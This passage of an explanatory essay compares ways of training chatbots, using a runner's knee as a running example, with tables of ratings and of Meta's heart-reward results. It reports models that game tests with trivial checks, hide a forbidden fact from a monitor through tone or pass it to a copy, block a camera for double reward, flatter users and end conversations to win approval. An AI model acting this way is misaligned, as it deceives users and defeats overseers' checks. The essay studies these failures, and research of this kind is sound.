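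Farquhar and colleagues state the advantage as a theorem about incentives. A system has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by setting it directly. Under ordinary training, a system choosing an action at step $i$ has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval, because nothing later enters the objective. The theorem covers only what training rewards, so a model could still pursue a long plan for another reason, such as a habit from earlier training.

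### What MONA prevented, and at what price

In the experiment closest to the runner's case, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. As with the runner, the first step can lower the standard for the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them but often failed a better set of tests that the researchers had held back. When each step was trained separately with the same rewards, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the held-back ones. The researchers had first prompted the model to program badly to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it learned.

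In another two-step task, a monitor penalized the model for passing on a forbidden fact in a written summary. Ordinary training taught the model to convey the fact through the summary's tone, but MONA did not. In a third environment, a small grid, a program could block a camera and collect the same reward twice. It learned to do this when training covered enough steps, but not when training covered only one.

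However, MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time but turned out to be brilliant. A method that relies on approval in advance would probably not have found it. They accept that MONA will, almost by definition, get less of the measured reward than ordinary training, and they don't recommend it for current systems, because people can still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

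In conversation, the loss would affect replies whose benefits are hard to foresee. If an overseer underrates clarifying questions, as raters of single replies tend to, a model trained with MONA will ask too few of them, and evidence from later turns will not correct this. Similarly, in the grid experiment, training over a single step became less reliable when the researchers added random errors to the approval, and with large errors, good results required a somewhat longer horizon.

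Running the conversation forward to improve the overseer's estimate brings the problem back. When the researchers based approval in the summary task on how a frozen copy of the model used the summary, the trained model learned to pass the forbidden fact to the copy. They rank ways of constructing approval by how much it depends on outcomes, and put simulating the rest of the task with the AI itself near the unsafe end. CollabLLM's reward is of this kind. It averages over simulated continuations of the conversation, which allows it to reward a good question but means it could also reward successful manipulation.

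These experiments show that MONA can remove the incentive for a two-step trick, but none of them included a user, so they don't measure how well an overseer can predict a person's reaction to a reply.

### When flattery pays at once

A third possible reply to the runner is: "You're obviously in great shape. Go and race on Saturday!" The runner is delighted and rates it 0.8. After the race the knee is worse, and the second reply gets 0.1.

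| First reply | Rating of first reply | Total over two turns | Immediate rating plus overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exercise plan | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| "Most people your age live with it" | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| "Go and race on Saturday!" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |

Training on the first rating alone rewards flattery most, while training on both ratings rewards lowering expectations most. The plan scores highest only in the last column, because this overseer foresees what will happen to the knee. An overseer who expected the race to go well, and predicted 0.6 instead of 0.1, would approve the flattery with a total of 1.4.

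Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern in recommendation systems. Sensational headlines get clicks now but reduce people's trust in the recommendations later, so a system that maximizes immediate clicks shows them and one with a longer horizon does not. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon can make some kinds of influence impossible and others not worth pursuing, but it can also hide the long-term harm of influence that is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve flattery within a single reply. Their theorem leaves in place the incentive to control the current reward and approval, which includes telling raters what they want to hear.

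The GPT-4o update that OpenAI began withdrawing on April 28, 2025, three days after its release, had a problem of this kind. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes, including the reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the primary reward signal. OpenAI also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

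*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because live comparisons with users gave favourable results. If users like flattery when they read it, training with a reward based on immediate reactions will produce flattery, and a test of immediate reactions will favour it too.

This is suggestive evidence against relying on a short horizon, but OpenAI changed several things at once and its explanation doesn't separate their effects. The remedies in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* include training and instructions that directly steer the model away from flattery, and stronger safeguards for honesty. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

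### Training on hearts

Meta has published a more controlled comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one, given the reply and up to ten turns of history. They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. The copies wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best, so nothing after the reply affected its score.

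The researchers then randomly assigned real users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The reported 95% intervals are roughly 19% to 37% for the larger increase and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both should be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. The paper's introduction says the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell 16%.

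The models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart to a friendly closing message, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The model with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time.

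Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model without that reward. This resembles the case of clarifying questions, which raters mark down. A goodbye earns a heart immediately, and the model loses no reward for ending the conversation. A short horizon neither rewards a model for steering later turns nor penalizes it for damaging them.

Han and colleagues did not measure whether the models agreed with false claims or encouraged bad decisions, so their study shows a reward for warmth more clearly than a reward for harmful flattery. There are signs of a reward for harmful flattery too, since the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals.

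Researchers disagree about whether raters should see a reply's consequences before judging it. Liang and co-authors propose simulating those consequences for the rater to reduce flattery. The runner, for example, would see a simulation of how the knee felt on Sunday before rating Saturday's advice. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on consequences is what makes multi-step hacking possible. They prefer to have overseers judge a reply by predicting its effects, and to improve the overseers. Their approach works best when the overseer is someone other than the user, because the reply has had no chance to influence that person.

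Han and colleagues suggest moving toward longer-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust. They found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week, although this is only a correlation. Retention would penalize a chatbot that says goodbye too soon, or whose flattery people come to resent. But it would reward the model whether the runner comes back because the exercises worked or because the model has convinced them that they can't manage without it.
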